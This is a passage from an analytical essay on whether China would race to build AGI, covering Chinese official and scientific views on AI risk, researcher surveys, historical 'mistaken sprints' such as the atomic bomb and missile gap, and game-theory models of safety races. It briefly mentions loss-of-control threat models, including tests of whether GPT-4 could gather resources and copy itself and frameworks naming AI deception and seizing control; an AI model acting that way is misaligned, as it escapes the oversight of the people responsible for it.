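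Chinese officials were aware of the Western debate. In a 2018 white paper, an institute under the industry ministry traced public worry about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to statements by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. The paper appeared in English as DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019).

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding gave mixed evidence on whether Chinese officials could make companies careful. He recalled that the government had banned some video games as addictive, at great cost to Tencent, and thought such a ban would be very hard to impose in America. But he said local governments carried out policy badly, and officials found it hard to write good rules on technical questions because few had worked at leading technology companies. He reported that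 people saw American and Chinese regulation as closer to each other than to Europe's, because both were fairly hands-off.

Western governments did no more than China about loss of control in those years. In October 2016 a White House committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021 dealt with uses such as hiring and policing, and left out AGI. The British government wrote in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, but it passed no law to address it. China's official statements on the risk went about as far as Britain's and further than those of the United States.

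### What laboratories did

Ding's 2018 report counted how few people at Chinese institutions took part in Western safety work. Of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference, only Ng worked for a Chinese institution, and he soon left it. The Future of Life Institute's safety research programme had funded 37 researchers, none at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

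These counts are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because an American charity chose the guests and the grants, and a researcher in Beijing might never have heard of either. But if Chinese laboratories had large safety programmes, somebody would probably have pointed them out to Ding, who was looking for them. In October 2018 Baidu did join the Partnership on AI, a group of mostly American companies and charities that discussed responsible AI, but it left in 2020.

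The best comparison is between laboratories building similar systems. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all employed alignment teams and published their results. In late 2022 OpenAI let an outside group test whether an early GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. The English-language record contains no comparable test by a Chinese laboratory before 2023, which supports the premise that a Chinese developer would be less careful than those three companies.

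Published safety work does not show that every Western developer took more care than Chinese developers. When Meta gave researchers its large language model OPT-175B in May 2022, it published tests for bias and toxic language. Zhipu and Tsinghua tested GLM-130B for much the same things a few months later. Neither group reported testing whether its model might escape control. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued for years that fears of losing control of AI were misplaced, while Huang and Gao had expressed such fears in print. Alexander preferred OpenAI to Meta and Meta to China, but published safety work gave little reason in 2022 to expect more care from Meta than from the makers of GLM-130B.

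### What the surveys can show

Grace and colleagues published the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2018. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, about 21%. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia gave an even chance of this within 30 years, while those who took them in North America gave an even chance within 74 years. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

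A difference of more than four decades is large, but it is only a difference in when respondents expected AGI. An engineer who expects AGI by 2046 may fear it or be eager for it. Grace also classed respondents as Asian by where they had studied as undergraduates, and many Chinese graduates in the field worked in America, so some of the "Chinese" answers came from the staff of American universities and companies.

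Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and colleagues reported a second survey in 2021, with 524 replies from a similar group of conference authors. About two thirds thought the field should give AI safety more priority. Respondents had little trust in either Chinese technology companies or Facebook to develop AI in the public interest. These main results pool all nationalities, so they reflect the views of an international group of researchers, not of researchers in China specifically.

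The most direct evidence is a survey conducted in China between May and July 2021 but made public only in March 2023. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, collected 1,032 valid answers through an online form and WeChat. They defined strong AI as AGI and superintelligence together, without requiring consciousness. In the survey, 68.4% of respondents said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77.1% said people should develop it.

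Those two figures add up to more than 145%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents believed both that strong AI endangered humanity's existence and that people ought to build it. The answers were similar among 63 holders of academic honours, of whom 72% saw an existential risk and 79% favoured development. Many Western AI researchers, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, took the same position. These answers gave little support to the hope that Chinese scientists would stop once they understood the danger.

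The survey has serious limits. Fewer than 300 of the respondents worked in AI, and more than a third worked outside science. The researchers distributed the survey through their own contacts, so people already interested in the topic were probably more likely to reply. The question about existential risk had no scale for probability, so respondents could answer yes whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%. Respondents outside AI were more likely to see a risk than those working in it.

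Zeng and Sun also thought Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreigners did, which seems to contradict Grace's result. Their comparison is unreliable because their figure of 89% for "by 2120 or after" seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", whereas in the foreign survey 90% expected strong AI by about 2109. The single date their respondents chose most often was 2050, close to the Asian median in Grace's survey.

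In an Ipsos poll of January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. The poll was about everyday AI products. It suggests that a Chinese government that wanted to slow AI would have had less public anger about AI to draw on than an American one, at least at first.

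### Overlooked abroad, or written for show?

Ding thought foreigners had missed a real debate in China about AI risk. His main evidence was a book that Tencent's research institute published with a government think tank in November 2017. The book discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At its launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua's law school said people should embrace AI and not worry too much, while the head of a Beijing institute for communications law wanted scholars to deal with the problems in advance. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate an international engineering body's report on ethical design. Ding noted, however, that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation.

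The Tencent book argued for AI regulation partly on competitive grounds. It said China should go from "being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation and regulation, and it treated leadership in ethics as a way to gain influence. A government that wants credit for good rules has a reason to write some, though a sceptic could call the book's position marketing. By then, a Huawei director was chairing the new committee on AI at the main international standards bodies.

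Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous writer living in China, gave the opposite view that April in a LessWrong post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. He was responding to Western readers encouraged by a new Chinese guideline on AI. He called it "a PR statement", one of the lists of pleasant sentiments that Beijing publishes after international events. He wrote that nobody in China was talking about it because they were busy complaining that Baidu's chatbot was worse than ChatGPT. He thought the government wanted to keep near-term AI from causing instability, which had nothing to do with extinction. Chinese scientists who worked with Western colleagues, he said, had also learned to put the right phrases in their papers.

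He added some details that others could check. The Chinese forums on AI safety were mostly in English, and most of their users were foreigners or people living abroad. Anyuan was the only significant organisation working on the subject, and it focused on recruitment. The only group doing technical work on alignment was funded entirely by its founder. About 400 people were working on the problem worldwide.

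Several readers objected. One complained that he offered almost no evidence, such as quotations from Chinese newspapers, for his factual claims. Another had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview on AI safety, which got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A Westerner who had done business in China thought that many senior leaders were engineers and would follow a technical argument about risk more easily than Western politicians. Ding had partly answered the last point in his podcast interview by distinguishing an engineering degree from experience at a leading technology company.

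Lao Mein's comments were less bleak than his post. He wrote that AI safety was not a strange idea in China, but that people discussed it briefly and then forgot it. When he raised it with colleagues, they usually said it sounded interesting and they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for such work. This points to a shortage of money and organisations more than hostility to the idea. It also fits the record before 2022, when the warnings were serious but hardly anyone was employed to act on them.

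He probably underrated the scientists. *Singularity Theory*, Zhou's essay and the 2021 paper were published in Chinese in Chinese journals, which would have been a poor way to impress foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a similar point about later statements by Huang and others. Whatever their motives, the scientists mainly influenced Chinese opinion, since they were among the most authoritative voices ordinary Chinese readers heard on the subject.

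### Which view held up

Anyuan is the Chinese name of Concordia AI, which has since become the main source on Chinese safety research for people who read only English. It published its first survey of the field in 2023, before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave copies to other guests. In later editions it found growing Chinese work on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, but little on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng argued in the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that foreigners underestimated how advanced the subject was in China. Concordia's business is promoting AI safety in China, so it has a reason to find progress, but it reads far more of the sources than its critics do.

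Official language has changed the most. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that mentioned that AI might seize resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. By September 2026 the framework was in its third version, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had warned of loss of control and of AI's use in biology. Progress was uneven. A technical standard for generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left them out.

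Zeng later said publicly what was only implied in the 2019 principles. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes his warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In February 2026 a state newspaper published an interview with him headlined *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (China Daily, 2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by experts and officials in both countries and found people in each who feared that AI might escape human control.

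There is less evidence of action by Chinese institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that leading institutions had formed a national AI safety association that year as China's equivalent of the British and American safety institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), wrote that it was not set up to test advanced models itself. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and others signed a safety pledge that included a system for testing models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gave the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence", in which Western readers find their own worries in Chinese documents because the English version uses the same words.

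The institute that helped write Tencent's book and produced the 2018 white paper also runs safety tests for AI models. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, these covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, or making things up. All fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10%.

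Lao Mein was therefore wrong to treat the official statements as empty, since the regulator now names loss of control as a danger, and wrong to doubt that an AI safety field would grow. He was closer to the truth about practice, because published results have lagged behind promises and test categories. Some of the change must be due to ChatGPT and much stronger Chinese models, so it does not prove that officials cared about extinction in 2021, but it is evidence against the belief that they never would. In August 2026 Concordia reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk monitor and that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

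## Whether there was a race at all

By 2022 Chinese laboratories could copy Western models about two years later, but that does not settle whether China was trying to build AGI first. Several writers complained in those years that people had assumed, without evidence, that it was. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made the fullest case in *Are you really in a race?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022. He feared a mistaken sprint, a crash programme to beat a rival who is not running one.

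Belfield thought American experts had made this mistake twice, against Nazi Germany in the 1940s and against the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. He relied mainly on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

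### The German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists split the uranium atom, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, which said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Little happened for two years. On 9 October 1941, after pressure from British scientists, Roosevelt approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project.

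Germany considered a similar programme and decided against it in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons:

- Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war.
- Other weapons needed the raw materials and workers.
- Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

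Heisenberg's doubt is slight evidence against the idea that a ruthless government will ignore a risk of destroying everyone, although the time and cost would probably have put Hitler off building a bomb anyway.

American scientists did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942, six months after Germany had dropped out of the race to build a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked in 1944, at 0.4% of American GDP. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war. Belfield concluded that the project's main effect was to make nuclear weapons arrive earlier, perhaps by a decade, and that the Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only because its spies stole so much from the project. The figure of a decade is a guess that depends on his belief that Congress would not have paid for such a project in peacetime.

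### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a committee of experts warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA were predicting several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. With that many, the Soviet Union might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and escaped retaliation.

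Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 not to build a large ICBM force. In 1961, by Ellsberg's account, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, when America had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

Ellsberg learned that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in three years and had chosen not to, which undermined his belief that it was set on world conquest. Belfield estimated that American fear of the missile gap brought the ICBM build-up forward by about five years.

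| | Atomic bomb | Long-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Call for an American programme | August 1939 | November 1957 |
| Rival decides against a crash programme | June 1942 | 1958 |
| American insiders learn of it | Late 1944 | 1961 |
| Time lost | About two and a half years | About three years |

Germany did not decide against a full-scale atomic bomb program until June 1942, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable when Roosevelt acted on it. The mistaken belief in a missile gap was easier to catch because the Army and Navy disputed the alarming estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s, though officials sidelined their objections.

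### The lessons for AI

Ellsberg's description of RAND reminded Belfield of his own colleagues. Ellsberg's friends there argued bluntly, talked only about work and believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg and another analyst, both in their late twenties, did not join the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people who worried about AI say the same about their own pensions.

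He feared that such people would come to believe in an "AGI gap", a more than 10% chance that a dangerous rival would build AGI first, and would call for a sprint. A sprint that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would have cost about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely sprint was an American project begun out of fear of a Chinese one. He did not deny that China had few alignment researchers or that an authoritarian government might misuse AI, but he doubted that either worry showed that China was sprinting.

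His main advice was that people should be "highly confident" a rival was sprinting before they called for a sprint themselves. He also wanted more research into how to find out.

Belfield was also suspicious of secrecy. In 1961 the American government gave the estimate that disproved the missile gap a classification above Top Secret, so the public went on believing in the gap. Ellsberg thought his access to secrets had misled him, since the false predictions had reached him as highly classified intelligence. People with access to secrets are also flattered by it, and they may keep quiet for fear of losing their clearances. One reader asked whether the AI safety community had a similar problem, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned of great danger while keeping much of its research private. Belfield replied that some secrecy was justified, but that people should be especially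 careful when someone tells them they are in a race and will not show them the evidence.

Belfield's remaining lesson was that scientists should not give up their power easily, because neither sprint could have happened without them. Another reader objected that Szilard and his colleagues had used their power very effectively, but to serve a false belief. Belfield replied that he meant scientists should not join a campaign for a sprint just because it is coming anyway, and should be willing to leave if they learn that there is no race. Altman's 2015 proposal to build AI before Google did, since nobody could stop AI from being developed, is a good example of the attitude Belfield was warning against.

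### Starting and continuing

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, thought this reasoning involved some hindsight. In 1941 it was possible that a murderous regime would get nuclear weapons first, and he thought the scientists had been right to act on that possibility. He wanted people who were uncertain about an enemy to weigh the possible outcomes, and he was not sure that scepticism was the right response.

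Belfield largely agreed. He had written in the essay that the scientists were arguably right to begin, and he now called the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 defensible. This is hard to reconcile with his own rule, under which Roosevelt would have had to wait, because nobody in 1941 could have been highly confident that Germany was sprinting.

A better rule would take account of the harm that could come from racing when there is no rival. America spent money on the Manhattan Project and eventually lost its nuclear monopoly, but the project was never very likely to kill the people who ran it. An AGI project might, so a government should want stronger evidence of a rival before starting one. But someone who thought a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

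Belfield and his critics agreed more easily that the new information of 1944 and 1961 did not stop either build-up. One reader thought the tragedy was the decision to continue after the German programme had ended, rather than Einstein's letter.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, did stop working on the bomb. He had gone to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico, with the British team because he feared a German bomb. Towards the end of 1944, a British colleague told him that there was no German programme to deter. He decided he had no reason to stay and asked to go home. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist to resign, and the authorities kept him from telling others why by threatening to deport him.

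One of Belfield's readers pointed out that the information Rotblat had was also available to the other scientists at Los Alamos, many of whom had also said they joined because of Germany. The reader drew a separate warning from the story, that people who have invested heavily in a project seldom leave when the reason for it disappears. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint was probably harder than not starting one. He added that Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading physicists had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but kept working on the programme after the government overruled them.

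Most of the OpenAI founders' stated reasons for building AGI also concerned a rival. Rotblat's example suggests that few of their employees would have left if the founders had learned in 2018 that Google was not close to AGI and that China had no AGI project.

Another commenter questioned the choice of cases. Belfield had mentioned underestimates of a rival, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they had not affected his conclusions. Belfield admitted that the essay would be inadequate as an argument about how often each mistake happens. He had meant it as a cautionary tale that a machine learning researcher might remember. He suspected that overestimates were more common, partly because armed forces and arms companies gain by exaggerating threats, but he wanted someone to count the cases.

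In July Belfield and Ruhl together published a more careful version, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They wrote that not all sprints are mistaken, and that not all mistaken sprints are dangerous. They called the scientists of 1942 "surely right", where the May version had said "arguably right". They still thought that better intelligence could have saved America a great deal of money and delayed the bomb.

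Belfield and Ruhl added a reason to expect such mistakes with AI. Missy Cummings, an expert on military automation, had pointed out that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so lure its rivals into spending heavily on something that may not be possible. Khrushchev's boasts had a similar effect, even though American satellites could photograph missile sites. Belfield and Ruhl thought the warnings in Washington of an "AI gap" with China showed how perception could mislead, since the United States and its allies still led in chips, important research and talent.

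### How talk of a race could start one

Other writers had begun to worry about the word "race" soon after China's plan of 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, examined the harm that might come from describing AI as a race, as well as from a real race. They feared that people who thought they were racing would cut corners on safety and governance, and that countries would be more likely to come into conflict. They suggested that researchers look for ways to talk about AI that would encourage cooperation. They thought the language of a race reflected real changes, including China's new ambitions and companies' competition for a small number of talented researchers, and they did not say the race was imaginary.

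In November 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding argued against what they called zero-sum thinking in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "Beyond the AI Arms Race". In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, but much of AI can benefit both sides. A better method for spotting tumours helps patients in China and the United States, whoever invents it. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) listed some of the connections between the two countries' industries, including papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers and Kai-Fu Lee's training institute in China, which drew on the expertise of North American computer scientists.

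In December 2019, Andrew Yang told viewers of a Democratic presidential debate that America might be losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

These critics were right about most uses of AI, but countries did compete over some. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) accepted that America, China and Russia were competing to develop military robots and autonomous weapons. Control of AGI might also be zero-sum if the first country to build it could dominate all the others. But an AGI that nobody could control would harm both America and China, and both would benefit from a safety method discovered in Beijing. Zero-sum thinking is therefore most misleading about loss of control, the danger the AI safety community cared about most.

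Talk of a race could produce one. American officials who believe that China is racing spend more on military AI, restrict exports and keep more research secret. Chinese officials cannot be sure that these measures are defensive, so they prepare for the worst. American analysts then report the Chinese preparations as proof that China was racing. Political scientists call this spiral a security dilemma, and Belfield regarded mistaken races as examples of it. Secrecy makes the spiral worse because each side has less information to correct its fears.

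Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, made the same point after ChatGPT's release, writing that describing AI as us versus them gives China a reason to join the race. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, challenged those who accept that risk because they expect America to win anyway. He wrote that an American victory is plausible, since it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing, but asked what America would do next, with China a year or two behind and now racing in earnest.

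The missile gap offers some support for the idea that words can escalate a conflict, though less than Belfield thought. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave a speech letting the Soviet Union know that America had discovered the truth about its missiles. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear test ever. Belfield described this as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. More plausibly, the speech humiliated Khrushchev and made him more willing to take risks. Belfield thought it might have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

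### Looking for a Chinese AGI project

Belfield suggested that a rival's sprint could be revealed if leading researchers stopped publishing, or if large amounts of compute or government money went to a single project. Spies, hackers and people who read public documents could all help spot these signs. By late 2022 outsiders already knew something about most of them.

| Possible sign of a sprint | What outsiders could see in China |
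|---|---|
| Leading researchers stop publishing | Huawei, Baidu and Tsinghua published papers on their largest models. The Beijing academy described Wu Dao 2.0 only in part |
| Thousands of chips go to one project | Tsinghua and Zhipu trained GLM-130B on 768 chips. OpenAI had wanted 5,000 in 2017 |
| Government money goes to AGI | Public funds supported AI of every kind, including a Beijing institute for general AI |
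| Officials announce a goal | The government planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. It gave no date or budget for AGI |

Most of this evidence points away from a crash programme. The strongest evidence for one is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and others shows that influential scientists wanted AGI, but they were only advising the government, which had not necessarily agreed.

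The people looking for evidence of a race were mostly researchers using public sources. The Georgetown centre studied chips, talent and published research, and Ding and DigiChina translated documents. A 2020 survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A survey like this finds projects that publicize their work. American intelligence agencies could look for secret ones, but the public knew almost nothing about what they had found, apart from a claim made years later that they had found no sign of the Chinese project Altman is said to have described.

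The better a search is, the more reassuring it is when it finds nothing. Suppose an analyst put the chance that China had a secret AGI project at 20%. If a search would detect such a project 80% of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 5%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, the chance would still be about 15%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Belfield wanted to fund better ways of looking. A government that could lower its estimate from 20% to 5% by paying for some analysts and satellite pictures should do so before it spends $84 billion.

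The people investigating whether there was a race were not neutral either. Belfield praised the Georgetown centre for using facts to counter talk of a race, and he thanked Toner, who worked there, for comments on his essay. Four years later, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* listed the centre among the organisations that had apparently shaped the Biden administration's belief that it had to stop China from reaching AGI first. The centre could have done both, because its figures showed that America was ahead and also showed officials where China was vulnerable.

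### Ó hÉigeartaigh's return to the subject

Ó hÉigeartaigh made a much stronger claim in 2025. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the story of an American race with China for global dominance had begun as a fiction and in important respects remained one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West, often among people who stood to profit from it. He argued that the real race to AGI was between companies based mostly in America, a point he also made in the title of an article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

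This fits the record of 2015 to 2017, when OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind long before they mentioned China. It also fits what the Chinese government has published since. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not gathered its compute into one project. If China had no national AGI project by March 2026, with much better models to build on, it probably had none in 2022.

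The Transformer article is not independent evidence, since its author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same subject. Public plans would also not reveal a secret project. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, although their companies have far less money than their American competitors. Rendall and colleagues concluded more cautiously that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but might feel compelled to if Americans kept insisting that it was.

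Nine years of American race talk have apparently not created the race it describes. This counts against the strongest version of the warning, that such talk would quickly do so, though a shortage of advanced chips may have held China back more than its intentions did. Race talk may already have done other damage. In 2025 a participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the American government's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things harder for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China who was in Shanghai at the time, told Transformer about the complaint.

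### A rival who keeps walking

Belfield's argument works best against a sprint. If China had no crash programme, America did not need to start one, hide its research or skip safety tests to finish first. But people who raised the China objection were usually resisting a slowdown, and their case did not depend on China racing. Germany had no serious bomb programme in 1942, so it would not have had a bomb by 1950 however slowly the Americans worked. Chinese companies, by contrast, were already training language models for commercial reasons in 2022 and would have continued without any order from Beijing. If the West had stopped for long enough, China could have overtaken it without racing.

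The absence of a race makes a shorter slowdown safer. A rival that is not racing takes longer to close a two-year lead, has less reason to exploit a pause, and may be willing to slow down too. However, one of Belfield's readers remarked that sprints probably start out as jogs, and a government can change its mind faster than analysts notice.

A minor case in Belfield's essay is awkward for supporters of a slowdown. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America would give up biological weapons, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield rightly listed this as a mistaken race, but it also shows a rival speeding up after America had stopped. The Soviet lead in germ warfare seems to have gained Moscow very little, but a lead in AGI might be worth a great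 deal more.

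## Game models of racing and restraint

People who raised the China objection usually took it as obvious that if China was close behind and would keep going whatever the West did, the West had to keep going too. Game theorists check this kind of inference by listing each side's options and what each side gets from every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone.

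Nobody had reliable numbers to put into a game model of an AGI race. Building one is still useful because people have to state how bad losing to China would be compared with everybody dying, which most informal versions of the China objection leave out.

### Cutting safety to finish first

The AI safety community had its own model of an AI race by 2013. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

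A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, for an average payoff of about 0.4. If the runner-up stays behind, it gets 0.6 × (1 − *e*), which is zero at an enmity of 1, so it cuts its safety. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. A lead of 0.2 therefore lets the leader keep a safety level of 0.2 at an enmity of 1, and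 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with maximum capability set at 1. At this value, dropping every precaution exactly offsets the largest possible gap in capability.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
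| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" suggests encouraging groups to merge, because extra teams nearly always increase the risk of disaster in its model. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

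"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that teams are safest when none of them knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

In the model, it is harmful for a team to learn that a real rival is three months behind. This need not conflict with Belfield's wish for governments to find out much more about their rivals, because he was asking whether there was a rival at all. Every team in the model already knows how many others are competing. A team that learned its only rival did not exist would have no reason to skimp on safety.

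Armstrong and colleagues did not model staying out of the race, which is the choice that matters for the China objection, but their formulas can be extended to cover it. Suppose there are two teams, with a maximum capability of 1, and everyone's capability will become known. If one team stays out from the beginning, the other has no competitor, so it takes every precaution and succeeds. The team that stayed out gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, staying out is worth 0.5 and entering is worth about 0.44 on average. Entering becomes the better choice when enmity passes about 0.7, which means that a team values a rival's safe AI less than 30% as much as its own.

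If the teams never learn anyone's capability, however, entering is better at every level of enmity, which supports the China objection. Under another assumption about information, the same model undermines the objection unless enmity is high. The model also assumes that a team without competitors would be careful, and that enough care removes all the danger. People who expected a Chinese developer to be careless even without competitors would reject the first of these.

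### Grace's three games

In her December 2022 essay, Grace assigned payoffs to the arms race and the suicide race, two-player games in which each player either builds or does not. In the arms race, building lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

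| Arms race | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| **A does not build** | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

A does better by building whether B builds (−1 rather than −10) or not (9 rather than 0). B is in the same position, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game people usually have in mind when they say that if the West does not build AGI, China will.

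In the suicide race, any building costs each player 10, and anyone who built has also paid the 1.

| Suicide race | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| **A does not build** | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Building is now worse for A in both columns. Grace's third game, the "safety-or-suicide race", mixes the other two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and a 50% chance that the players go on to the ordinary arms race.

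| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% chance of destruction | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A does not build** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who builds alone wins 9 half the time and loses 11 the other half, an average of −1, so A should hold back if B is holding back. If B is building, A should build too, since building gives A −6 and holding back gives −10. Both players building and both holding back are therefore equilibria, and the second is much better for everyone.

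Grace observed that a low enough risk turns this game back into the arms race and a high enough risk turns it into the suicide race, but she did not calculate the thresholds. If *p* is the probability that building destroys everything, a lone builder gets 9 − 20*p* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is below 0.45. When both build, each gets −1 − 10*p* on average, which is better than the −10 from being conquered when *p* is below 0.9. So a player should always build when *p* is below 0.45, copy the other player when it is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never build when it is above 0.9.

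Given these thresholds, Grace's game does not refute the China objection at Ord's risk estimate of 10% or the survey median of 5–10%. At those levels, her numbers make building the better choice regardless of what the rival does.

But she also assigns the same loss, 10, to being conquered and to extinction, and very few people believe the two are equally bad. Suppose instead that the winner can take only 2 units from the loser, while in extinction each side still loses 10. The table shows A's average payoff under both assumptions.

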